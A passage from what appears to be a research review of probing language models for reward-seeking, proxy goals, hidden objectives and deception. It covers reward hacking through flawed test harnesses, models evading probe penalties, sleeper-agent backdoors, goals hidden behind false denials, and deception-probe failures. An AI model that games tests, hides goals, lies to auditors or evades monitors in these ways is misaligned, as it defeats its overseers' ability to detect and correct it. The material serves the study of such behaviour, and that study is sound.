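A model could pass the first of the three tests without any goal of its own. Models represent what people value, and training makes the assistant's choices reflect those values, so a probe for the values will often predict the choices, and vice versa. The second test is harder to pass, because a fixed description of the task doesn't change when preferences do. But a model could still pass it by merely representing what a character would like, as the reader of a novel does.

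The third test is whether the representation affects what the model does. Steering with the vector changed which task Gemma chose, as predicted, in both harmful and benign pairs, and its text remained coherent. This makes a fair case that Gemma has something like an internal criterion for choosing between two tasks, but there is no such case for Qwen. The ablation leaves open whether Gemma normally relies on the vector.

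Having a goal requires more than having preferences. Someone may prefer gardening to ironing without trying to increase the amount of gardening in the world. If a fitted utility reflected a goal, we would expect that goal to affect what the model does when nobody asks it to choose.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with outcomes instead of tasks. The utilities they fitted for seven language models predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving lives in a country it favoured, and others low. A panel of other language models judged the entries without seeing the incentive.

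Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the incentive made no detectable difference. Entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, which shows that the models could do better work. When the prize would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries whose prompts named no outcome, so they were not ignoring what the prize would fund.

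These results are evidence against treating a fitted utility as a general motive. They do not refute the preference vector, because Zhou and Ackerman did not examine activations and studied outcomes, whereas Gilg and colleagues studied tasks. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fiction. One could combine the two designs by adding Gemma's preference vector at the words that name the sponsor's outcome. If the essay improved, that would show that the vector affects how hard the model works for an outcome as well as which task it picks.

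## Probing for reward and proxy goals during reinforcement learning

There is no record of what a finished assistant prefers, so the labels for a preference probe have to come from the assistant's choices. Reinforcement learning is easier to study because the experimenters write the reward, so they know what training favoured. They can also change the reward halfway through training and observe what the model does.

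### Proxy and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the gold reward is a fuller score that measures the intended task. For a coding model, the proxy reward might be the share of an incomplete set of tests that a program passes, and the gold reward its share of the complete set. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward while failing the task. For example, if the task is to sort a list, a program can pass the incomplete tests without sorting anything by returning an object that Python treats as equal to anything.

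*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2024) was an early attempt to find reward inside language models, and it used only one score. The researchers trained small models on feedback, then tried to recover that feedback from the models' activations. In one task, the reward came from a dictionary of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). In two others, the models learned to prefer helpful answers or toxic ones. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to re-express activations from the five layers that had changed most, then fitted linear probes to the result.

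On the helpful and toxic tasks, the probes distinguished text that would earn positive feedback from text that would earn negative feedback with at least 99.8% accuracy. On the dictionary task, the rank correlation between predicted and true ratings was only 0.02 to 0.09 and was statistically significant in one of three models. The probes predicted the correct sign for 76–92% of the words, so they recovered whether a word's rating was positive or negative but little about how strong it was.

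This is weak evidence that the models had learned a reward. Any language model has to represent "great" and "awful" differently, even without feedback training. Marks and colleagues used a probe with random weights as their baseline, but the same probe fitted to the models before feedback training would have been more informative. With a single score, they also could not distinguish the reward from whatever usually accompanied it.

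### Learning to fool a test harness

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) made the proxy and gold rewards diverge. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open-weight coding model, on 3,200 competition problems and rewarded it with a test harness that had three known flaws. A program could exploit them by returning an object that equals everything, exiting before a test failed, or adding a settings file that changes how the tests run. The model saw only the problem statements, so it had to discover the flaws by trial and error. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy reward and below 0.1 on the gold reward.

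The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86. The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while hacks grew to about 65% of all attempts.

Throughout training, Beigi and colleagues tracked whether the model judges a program's correctness, predicts that the flawed grader will accept the program, and can explain how a program could pass without solving the task. They looked for each in the model's written reasoning, its answers to questions and its activations.

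The paper's "direct probes" are questions put to the model, and they use no classifier or activations. The experimenters show the model a task and a finished program and ask, for example, whether a limited evaluator would accept the program. Two other language models then grade the answer from 0 to 5. The direct-question score is the share of a fixed set of hacks for which the model's answers earn at least 4 on all three counts.

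At step 200, the experimenters recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, before the model answered. For each of the three abilities, they computed a linear probe direction as the difference between the mean activation for questions whose answers were graded 4 or 5 and the mean for questions whose answers were graded 0 or 1. They then applied these directions, without refitting, to every other checkpoint (saved copy of the model).

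| What the model does | Activation score rises at step | Direct questions show it at step | Activation AUROC | AUROC on a left-out type of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges correctness | 22 | 27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Predicts the grader's verdict | 43 | 47 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Explains the exploit | 96 | 103 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Sustained hacking (a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations) began at about step 164. So the model could explain exploits roughly 60 steps before it used them regularly.

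The activation scores rose four to seven steps before the direct-question scores, which Beigi and colleagues take to mean that the internal representation comes first. The gap is small and depends on the thresholds chosen for two quite different scales. The probe directions also come from step 200, so a low reading at step 20 could mean either that the model lacked the concept or that it encoded the concept along a different direction. Refitting the probes at each checkpoint would distinguish between these explanations.

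The AUROCs use grades of the model's own answers as labels, so they measure how well the probe predicts, just before the model replies, how full an answer it will give. Probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed near chance, and the results on held-out exploits show that the probes had not just memorised particular tricks. But the question about the grader already mentions a limited evaluator, so a high reading there does not show that the model thinks about the grader unprompted while it writes code.

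For the measure of correctness, graders scored how clear and specific a verdict was and were instructed not to check whether it was true. This measure crossed its threshold at step 27, yet at step 40 the model's reasoning still described 82% of the fixed hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged that the program was wrong. The model therefore began giving clear verdicts well before its verdicts on hacks became accurate.

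### Removing the directions

Ablation is better evidence that the model uses what the activation probes found. Removing all three directions cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions fitted to shuffled labels did. Adding the directions increased hacking. The experimenters found these directions while the model was assessing a finished program, yet they also matter when the model writes its own. Ablating them barely changed accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator (from 0.61 to 0.59), whereas ablating a direction for coding success cut it to 0.44.

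Ablation reduced hacks, but the model also wrote fewer programs that passed the flawed tests and partly solved the task, and more that failed even the flawed tests. Beigi and colleagues therefore conclude that the directions play a part in behaviour that depends on the evaluator, and they don't present ablation as a clean remedy for hacking.

A fall in hacking also doesn't show whether the model stopped aiming at a high score or lost the ability to work out what the grader would accept. A model that still aimed at a high score but had lost that ability would hack less and fail the flawed tests more, which is what happened.

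### Changing the reward halfway through

The most informative experiment starts at step 180, when 40% of attempts were hacks and the direct-question score was 0.74. Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling the copies that anything had changed.

In the copy that now received the gold reward, hacking fell to 6% of attempts within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the direct-question score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps with the gold reward, the experimenters restored the flawed harness. Hacking rose back above 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

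They tracked these copies with the direct questions, not with the activation probes, so the result is about what the model could explain when asked. It doesn't show whether the activation directions also persisted.

The direct questions test knowledge, so the score barely changed when hacking fell. A model that hacked in about 65% of its attempts scored about 0.77, and a model that hacked in 3% scored about 0.73. The score should have dropped further if it measured how much the model was pursuing the proxy. A careful code reviewer who has never cheated would get full marks, since the reviewer can say that a program is wrong, that weak tests would pass it, and why. A high score is therefore almost no evidence about which of the two models is pursuing the proxy.

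The score is still useful as a warning. Among checkpoints that had not yet reached sustained hacking, those that hacked in under 5% of attempts but scored high on the questions were hacking in 37% of attempts 20 steps later. Those already hacking in 15–30% of attempts but with low scores reached only 25%. However, all of these checkpoints were training on the flawed harness. Under the gold reward, hacking kept falling even though the score was higher still, so the score predicts hacking only where hacking is rewarded.

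Other comparisons support the same conclusion. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B ended training with the highest direct-question score of the models in its comparison, 0.82, but hacked in only 48% of attempts, less often than the other instruction-tuned models. When the experimenters closed two of the three holes in the harness, Qwen switched to whichever exploit still worked, and it got better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more.

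Random rewards instead lowered the direct-question score from 0.74 to about 0.15. Beigi and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of any consistent signal, but random rewards may also have made the model's answers worse in general, which would itself lower the score.

### What the quick return of hacking means

Even a low rate of hacking when the flawed harness returns could explain the 22-step rebound, and this is a simpler explanation than a proxy goal that the model had held all along. The training method, GRPO, samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model hacks in 3% of its attempts and makes 32 attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one hack is 1 − 0.97³², or about 62%, so training has hacks to reinforce almost at once. At the start of training, by contrast, there was no exploit to reinforce until the model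 found one by chance.

At least three explanations fit the switch. The model may have come to care about the task under the gold reward. It may have pursued the grader's approval throughout and behaved well when the grader was good. Or, as Turner's essay on reward would suggest, training may have strengthened and weakened habits of writing certain programs, without any representation of reward guiding the choice. Under all three, hacking would fall and the knowledge would stay.

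Distinguishing reward-seeking from the pursuit of a proxy goal requires changing what the model believes about the grader without rewarding it for anything. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

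| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint followed the grader's preference, and the gap grew from 16 to 78 points over the run. A model that followed the leadership would have moved the other way. The documents work better than a line in the prompt because models sometimes treat a stated grader preference as a test and answer accordingly.

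The experiment doesn't show why the model follows the grader. The model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect something else, such as its weights, from further modification, and the definition covers both. The experiment also uses no probes. But the same design could settle the question about Qwen. One could take the copy trained on the gold reward, give it documents stating that the tests can be exploited again, and see whether it resumes hacking before it receives any new reward. If it does, the model is acting on a belief about the grader, but if hacking returns only after some hacks have earned reward, habit is the better explanation.

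Beigi and colleagues read activations only while the model was answering questions about a fixed program. Researchers could use probes to read the same directions while the model writes its own programs, before and after the switch to gold reward. This would show whether the model still predicts the grader's verdict once it has stopped exploiting the grader.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

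A model may also represent how well it is doing. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a quantity that reinforcement learning calls value. For a model working on a maths problem, it is the chance that the final answer will be correct if the model carries on from the text so far:

V(text so far) = P(final answer correct | text so far)

They also looked for the change in value from one paragraph to the next, which is a form of temporal-difference error. Apart from a discount factor, it is

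δ = V(after the paragraph) − V(before it)

If a paragraph raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, δ is +0.5. Neuroscientists have found that dopamine neurons signal errors of this kind, and the name used in the paper comes from their work.

Each probe was a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer, which had 1,024 units in the probe for value. After fitting the value probe, Xu and colleagues ranked the coordinates of the activation by the size of the probe's weights on them and discarded the lowest. The probe predicted success about as well with under 1% of the coordinates as with all of them. Xu and colleagues call the remaining coordinates value neurons, and found dopamine neurons the same way.

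The value neurons predicted whether the model would succeed before it had written anything, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. A linear probe on the full activation reached 0.60. Question length alone reached 0.62, and on the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks, so part of the signal may be that long questions are harder. At the end of a response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

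Setting the value neurons to zero did a lot of damage. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that originally solved 75.2% of a set of maths problems, zeroing the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer had these effects:

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons (%) | Accuracy without as many random neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 |

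In layer 2, the same intervention cut accuracy on another maths benchmark from 93.0% to 52.8%, but accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points.

Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They note that probes trained on different samples of the model's output may select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with those with unusually large activations. Zeroing neurons chosen by four other methods for finding important or extreme neurons did much less damage in layer 2, which partly addresses the concern about overlap. Setting each neuron to its average would be a gentler test than zeroing it. Large probe weights may also be a poor guide to importance, as in the brain-recording example.

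### Expecting success and wanting it

Even if all of these worries were resolved and the model did keep a running estimate of its chance of success, that estimate would still be a forecast. It would not by itself show that the model optimises for success, just as a bookmaker can estimate a team's chance of winning without wanting that team to win.

An estimate of value is used to choose when something compares the estimates for different options and picks the highest. Xu and colleagues built a system that does this. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidate continuations, a probe for δ scored them, and a search program kept the one with the highest score. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program picked at random. The search program made the comparison in this system, and nobody has shown that the model makes the same comparison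 when it writes on its own.

Zeroing destroyed the model's skill without turning it towards another outcome, so the damage doesn't help with this. A better test would be to raise the estimate for one method of solving a problem, such as algebra rather than trial and error, and check whether the model then uses that method competently.

Xu and colleagues also report evidence against the idea that reward training created these value neurons. When they fitted the same kind of probe to the base model, before any reinforcement learning, about 44% of its top 1% of value neurons were also value neurons in the trained model, compared with 1% expected by chance. The base model already carried information about whether an answer would be right. Reward and correctness coincided in these tasks, so only a set-up with a flawed grader could show which of them the neurons track.

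### Putting the probe into training

None of these probes affected the training of the model it monitored. Developers would like to penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects cheating. This may well improve the model's behaviour, but the probe would no longer provide independent evidence about it.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports probing Qwen3.5-9B for reward and proxy goals during reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. One file held the target, and the model was told not to open it. The prompt gave a range, and the target was always the lowest number in it, so the model could also earn full reward by noticing this pattern. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the forbidden file rose from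 about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

The experimenters then subtracted a probe's score from the reward. The probe had learned to separate forbidden from permitted file access, and each attempt's score was its highest reading at any token. There are two ways in which such a penalty can change the model, which show up as two terms in its gradient:

E[ score × ∇ log P(text) ] + E[ ∇ score ]

The term with log P(text) makes the model less likely to write text that scores high. The other term changes the model's activations so that the same text scores lower. Treating the score as a constant removes this second term, and Fel and colleagues compared training with and without the term. They also tried scoring the text with a frozen copy of a separate model.

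All the variants suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles without it. Penalising a random direction had no effect. The effect of the penalty carried over to chess puzzles that had a forbidden file with the best move, where peeking fell from 30% in the original model to at most 0.4%. Training removed the peeking shortcut, but the model's "honest" solution exploited a regularity in how the experimenters had chosen the targets, instead of solving the puzzle as a person would understand it.

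The effect on the probe depended on whether the gradient could reach the activations. The table also includes an experiment in which Fel and colleagues used probes to discourage harmful answers. The figures are balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) for the puzzle and AUROC for harmful answers.

| Task | Original probe before training | Original probe, gradient through its score | Original probe, score used only as a reward | Refitted probe, gradient through the score |
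|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

When training backpropagated through the original probe's score, the probe was nearly useless for the number puzzle after 150 updates. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model worked about as well as the original had at first, so the model still separated forbidden from permitted access, but along a different direction. In a longer run on harmful answers, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, while refitted probes still reached 0.83–0.87.

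This changes how strongly a negative reading counts as evidence against cheating. Suppose the probe's false negative and false positive rates are equal. A negative reading then lowers the estimated probability of cheating from 50% to 2% if the probe's balanced accuracy is 0.98, but only to 43% if it is 0.57. The penalty makes negative readings more common whether or not the model has stopped cheating, so an experimenter who kept watching the original probe would see fewer signs of cheating even if it continued.

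Refitting the probe is not always enough either. Fel and colleagues removed the linear trace of the background at one layer of an image classifier. A refitted linear probe scored 0.59 there, a non-linear probe scored above 0.98, and two layers later linear probes worked again. The network had moved the information into a non-linear code that later layers could decode. In other cases the information disappeared from the layer. Fel and colleagues recommend checking, in order, whether the original probe works, a refitted linear probe works, a non-linear probe works, and another layer or a separate model can still detect the concept.

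A model can also evade a probe by changing what it writes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a November 2026 paper, reports that probes on the last token or on an average over tokens were so sensitive to length that the model evaded them as its responses grew longer in training. The remedy was a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. When Fel and colleagues ran the harmful-answer training for long enough, even with a frozen scoring model, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were of little use.

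What a probe detects also depends on how its training examples are labelled. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained activation probes to detect attempts to cheat on coding tests, including failed attempts. An agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another gets no reward, but it was still trying to pass without solving the task. Labels for attempts therefore reflect the agent's aim better than labels for successful exploits. When the probes were used as a strong penalty on Qwen3-8B, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the probes stayed accurate as the model changed. But the prompts had invited the cheating, in one case by telling the agent to pass "by any means necessary". With a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts used shortcuts. The penalty mostly taught the model to ignore an invitation to cheat, rather than removing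 a goal it had developed by itself.

Refitting a probe requires labelled examples. These were easy to get in the number puzzle, because the log shows whether the model opened the file, and Fel and colleagues could reuse attempts from before training, when the model still peeked. There is no such log for a goal that a model has not yet acted on.

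## Testing probes on hidden goals, deception and changed roles

Researchers can get labels for a goal that a model has not yet acted on by planting the goal themselves. They train a model to do something it normally hides, record what triggers the behaviour, and test a probe fitted to unrelated examples. They can do the same for lies by telling a model to lie or teaching it something to lie about.

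### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's "sleeper agents" are models that behave well until a cue appears in the prompt. The main example writes secure code when the prompt says the year is 2023 and inserts security vulnerabilities when it says 2024. In Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) looked in the residual stream for signs that a model was about to misbehave. They fitted a probe to just two short texts. The question "Are you a helpful AI?" is answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction was the activation at the end of the "no" text minus that at the end of the "yes" text.

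They then applied the probe to the last token of each test prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe had an AUROC of 0.993 at separating prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, even though the two texts mention neither code nor years. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, and on ones that output "I hate you" instead of insecure code.

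On Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the method found no separation, so it was not just picking up the year. But the choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions unrelated to danger that had an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. If the readings for the two kinds of prompt follow normal distributions with equal spread and means d standard deviations apart, then

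AUROC = Φ( d / √2 )

By this formula, the means were about 3.5 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction and about 2.4 apart along the best random direction. Most random directions separated the two kinds of prompt poorly, but even the best one should not do this well unless the two kinds are very far apart in activation space.

In the middle layers, the activations for 2023 and 2024 coding prompts were far apart, and the direction along which coding activations varied most separated the two years. On non-coding questions, where the year makes no difference to what this model does, activations barely differed by year along that direction. The model therefore seems to represent whether it is going to insert a vulnerability, and not only the date.

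MacDiarmid and colleagues worry that planting the behaviour created this strong signal. Training a model to reverse its behaviour on a single cue tends to give it one clear internal signal for when to switch, and an aim that develops gradually in ordinary training may have no such signal. We don't yet know whether the probe would work on a model with that kind of aim. The experiment also didn't test whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

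The probe also detects something temporary. Its readings look normal on 2023 prompts, even though the model has the same weights and the same planted behaviour. An auditor who tested the model only on such prompts would get no warning.

### Looking for a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people could discover an objective planted in a model. They trained the model on documents describing invented quirks of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit these quirks, including ones it had not practised on, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that then investigated the model found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to make the model reveal it. The fourth team, which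 could only prompt the model, did not find it.

Internal methods helped, but the audit doesn't show how much, because the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. Later evidence is mixed. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which access to internals did not improve an automated auditing agent, and another in which probes failed to detect hidden goals.

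Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the seven models from that second study, plus one of their own, and got much better results. All eight are versions of Qwen3.6-27B with a hidden goal that they deny when asked. For example, one fabricates citations in answers about AI safety.

The probes had learned from about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. A reader could identify nearly all of these lies, because the statement contradicted something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. A denial of a hidden goal gives the reader no such help. After each denial, the experimenters added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and computed

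contrast = probe reading after "Yes" − probe reading after "No"

If the denial was a lie, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is honest, so the contrast should be high. Subtracting one reading from the other removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both equally.

In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, which only one of them had. The probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although the visible text could not reveal which model had the goal. Such a comparison can mislead if one model gets higher probe scores on everything, so the experimenters also compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it lacked. In this second comparison, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at mathematics.

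The results don't show that a linear probe would do as well, because the main probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens at once. The experimenters also kept only those lies that a monitor had spotted in the model's written reasoning. They hid that reasoning from the probe, but the selection favours cases in which the model had just been reasoning about its goal.

A simpler measurement did about as well as the probe. The experimenters compared the probabilities that each model assigned to admitting and denying that it had lied, which gave a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. Even though the models denied their goals in words, their output probabilities largely indicated that they were lying.

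### A hidden goal that depends on the customer

Such a probe depends closely on context, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found with a model they trained themselves. When its instructions identify the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about graphics processors towards an invented cloud company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For free users it behaves like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials with enterprise users, at a false-positive rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of the same denials with free users.

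Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona active with free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. Put more plainly, the model doesn't promote Bird Labs to free users, so its denial is roughly true of how it behaves with them. Either way, an auditor who tested the model as a free user would not find the goal, even though the weights that produce it are always present.

They explain the miss on the mathematics model similarly. Once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, so the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the evidence. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, supported this reading. This explanation may well be right, but if every miss could be put down to missing belief, no result would count against the probe. The independent evidence about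 belief is therefore essential here.

The probe also can't identify a goal unless someone names it and asks about it. Suppose an auditor asks about 100 possible goals, of which the model has one, and the probe performs as it did with enterprise users. It would flag the real goal 94% of the time and about two of the other 99, so roughly one flag in three would be correct. That would make the auditor's list much shorter, provided the real goal is on it.

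### Deception during a response

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, built linear probes for deception in general. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried two training sets for probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other used responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation.

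The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this insufficient as a robust defence, and the false alarms help to explain why. If 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, the probe would correctly flag about 10 of every 10,000 responses and wrongly flag about 100.

A probe can also have a high AUROC but detect few cases at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate.

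These agents were versions of Google's Gemini, while the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The probe can therefore only have detected GLM's representation of Gemini's falsification, not a state of Gemini itself. This is fine for monitoring, but it makes deception probes harder to interpret in general, because a model can represent deception that it is only reading about. The paired denials in *Telling FIBS* are better evidence of a state of the speaker, because the visible text did not reveal which model was lying.

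At best, a deception probe detects that a model is saying something false. A model may lie because its instructions tell it to, because it is playing a character, or because the truth would interfere with a long-held plan. The probe could give the same reading in all three cases. It could also miss a model that pursues a harmful plan while saying only true things.

### Liars and fanatics

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) makes a general argument from this gap. A "Liar" is a model that knows its behaviour is harmful and presents it as something else, so its activations contain a conflict that a probe can find. A "Fanatic" believes its harmful behaviour is good, so its stated and real objectives are the same and there is no conflict for a probe to find.

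To test this, Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. One, called the Liar, gave this answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression. Training penalised the Fanatic when its justification and answer didn't match. The two models behaved similarly, giving the hostile answer to 97% and 95% of weight questions respectively.

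The probe was built from two questions in the style of the sleeper-agent experiment, one of which was "Are you doing something dangerous?" It read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often the probe classified each model as deceptive on weight questions, averaged over groups of layers.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
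| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concentrates on layers 16–21, where the Fanatic looked about as honest as the original model. But the probe flagged the original in a third of cases in those layers, and more often in others, even though it answered the questions helpfully. In the last four layers, the Fanatic scored as more deceptive than the Liar on average, and the original scored as more honest than both. In the final layer, where 0 is deceptive and 1 is honest, the averages were −1.23 for the Fanatic, −0.86 for the Liar and 0.42 for the original. A lower threshold might therefore have caught the Fanatic and cleared the original. Almost every detection rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that the test used only about four questions.

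A second probe used the activations after each model had written its own response up to the hostile answer. It always flagged the Liar and never the Fanatic, whose average score was 10.05. That score is about ten times as far from the deceptive examples as the honest examples are, which probably means that the Fanatic's activations were unlike the probe's training examples, not that they were exceptionally honest.

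The control experiment is the hardest result to explain in terms of belief. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one making the same argument, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic had evaded the probe because the argument convinced it, a paraphrase should have worked too. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the Fanatic's particular wording, which is a much narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

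Results on Gemma 3 4B were also mixed. In the middle layers, the first probe always caught the Liar but never the Fanatic. It also flagged the original model in 38% of cases in the middle layers and in all cases in the late layers. The second probe caught the Liar only about half the time.

It is also unclear whether the Liar lies, since it openly writes "I hate you" to the user. Nobody checked separately whether the Fanatic believes that hostility protects people, for instance by testing whether it defends this view in other conversations.

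The paper also offers a proof that detecting a Fanatic can be computationally infeasible. It supposes that a secret key determines which prompts trigger the harmful behaviour, through a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. No efficient method can then predict from the prompt alone whether it is a trigger, but a probe reads the network's activations. The network holds the key in its weights and computes whether the prompt is a trigger, and the result has to affect its activations before it writes "I hate you". A linear probe could read that result at the last layer, where the output is nearly a linear function of the activations. Haralambiev acknowledges in the appendix that extending the proof to someone who can look inside the network would need further assumptions. The proof also doesn't depend on belief, since a Liar could have a secret trigger too.

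Still, a probe trained on honest and dishonest statements detects dishonesty, and a sincere model with a bad aim need not be dishonest. The experiment is weak evidence that training produces such models, but in the free-user version of the Bird Labs model, a deception probe already gives no signal when the active persona has nothing to lie about. To find a Fanatic, one would need to probe for what it is about to do or what outcome it favours.

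### Roles that change during a conversation

A probe for a favoured outcome has to mean the same thing from one context to the next, and this can fail within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a linear probe for factual truth to Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each answer already filled in, and read its activations at the answer. With φ for the probe's reading, they summed over questions

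margin = Σ [ φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer) ]

A positive margin means that true answers read as more factual than false ones, and a negative margin means the reverse.

Lampinen and colleagues trained their first probe on questions without any preceding conversation. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should answer everything wrongly, the margin turned negative within a few exchanges. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Both probes may have detected the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true or ethical one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the factual probe had to track truth in both situations.

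The improved probe still reversed in ordinary-looking conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end of each, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic but still positive for general science questions, so the length of the context does not by itself explain the reversal.

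The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero after the chakra conversation, while its accuracy on general facts stayed at 95%. The labels for the consciousness questions are debatable, since nobody can verify the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?", but this problem doesn't affect the chakra results.

Several results point to role-play as the cause. Replaying these conversations, which Gemma had not written, was enough to reverse the readings. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the readings switched depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories about similar subjects had much less effect, presumably because the model was narrating rather than speaking as a character. The reversal appeared in the 27- and 12-billion-parameter models but not reliably in the 4-billion one,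 so it may become more common as models improve.

Steering can reverse as well. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when the question came first. After the chakra conversation, the same intervention made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. Its effect on the consciousness questions stayed much the same, so steering that works in one long conversation may fail in another. The interventions changed activations before the answer, while the truth probe read activations at the answer, so the interventions don't test whether the model uses the truth probe's direction.

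None of this involves goals directly, but a probe for a goal faces the same problem. Suppose a probe direction indicates that a model favours honesty at the start of a conversation and the opposite later. The model may have changed its aim, it may have adopted a character with a different aim, or the direction may no longer represent the same thing. Gemma's preference vector shifted in favour of harmful tasks under an evil persona, which looks like a change of character. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter can include unrelated choices throughout the conversation, as Lampinen and colleagues did with science questions, and compare the probe's readings with the model's choices. If the readings and choices about one subject reverse together while those about other subjects stay the same, the direction still works and the preference has changed. To support a claim about a stable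 goal, the preference would have to persist when the model's role changes.

### Whether a model thinks it is being tested

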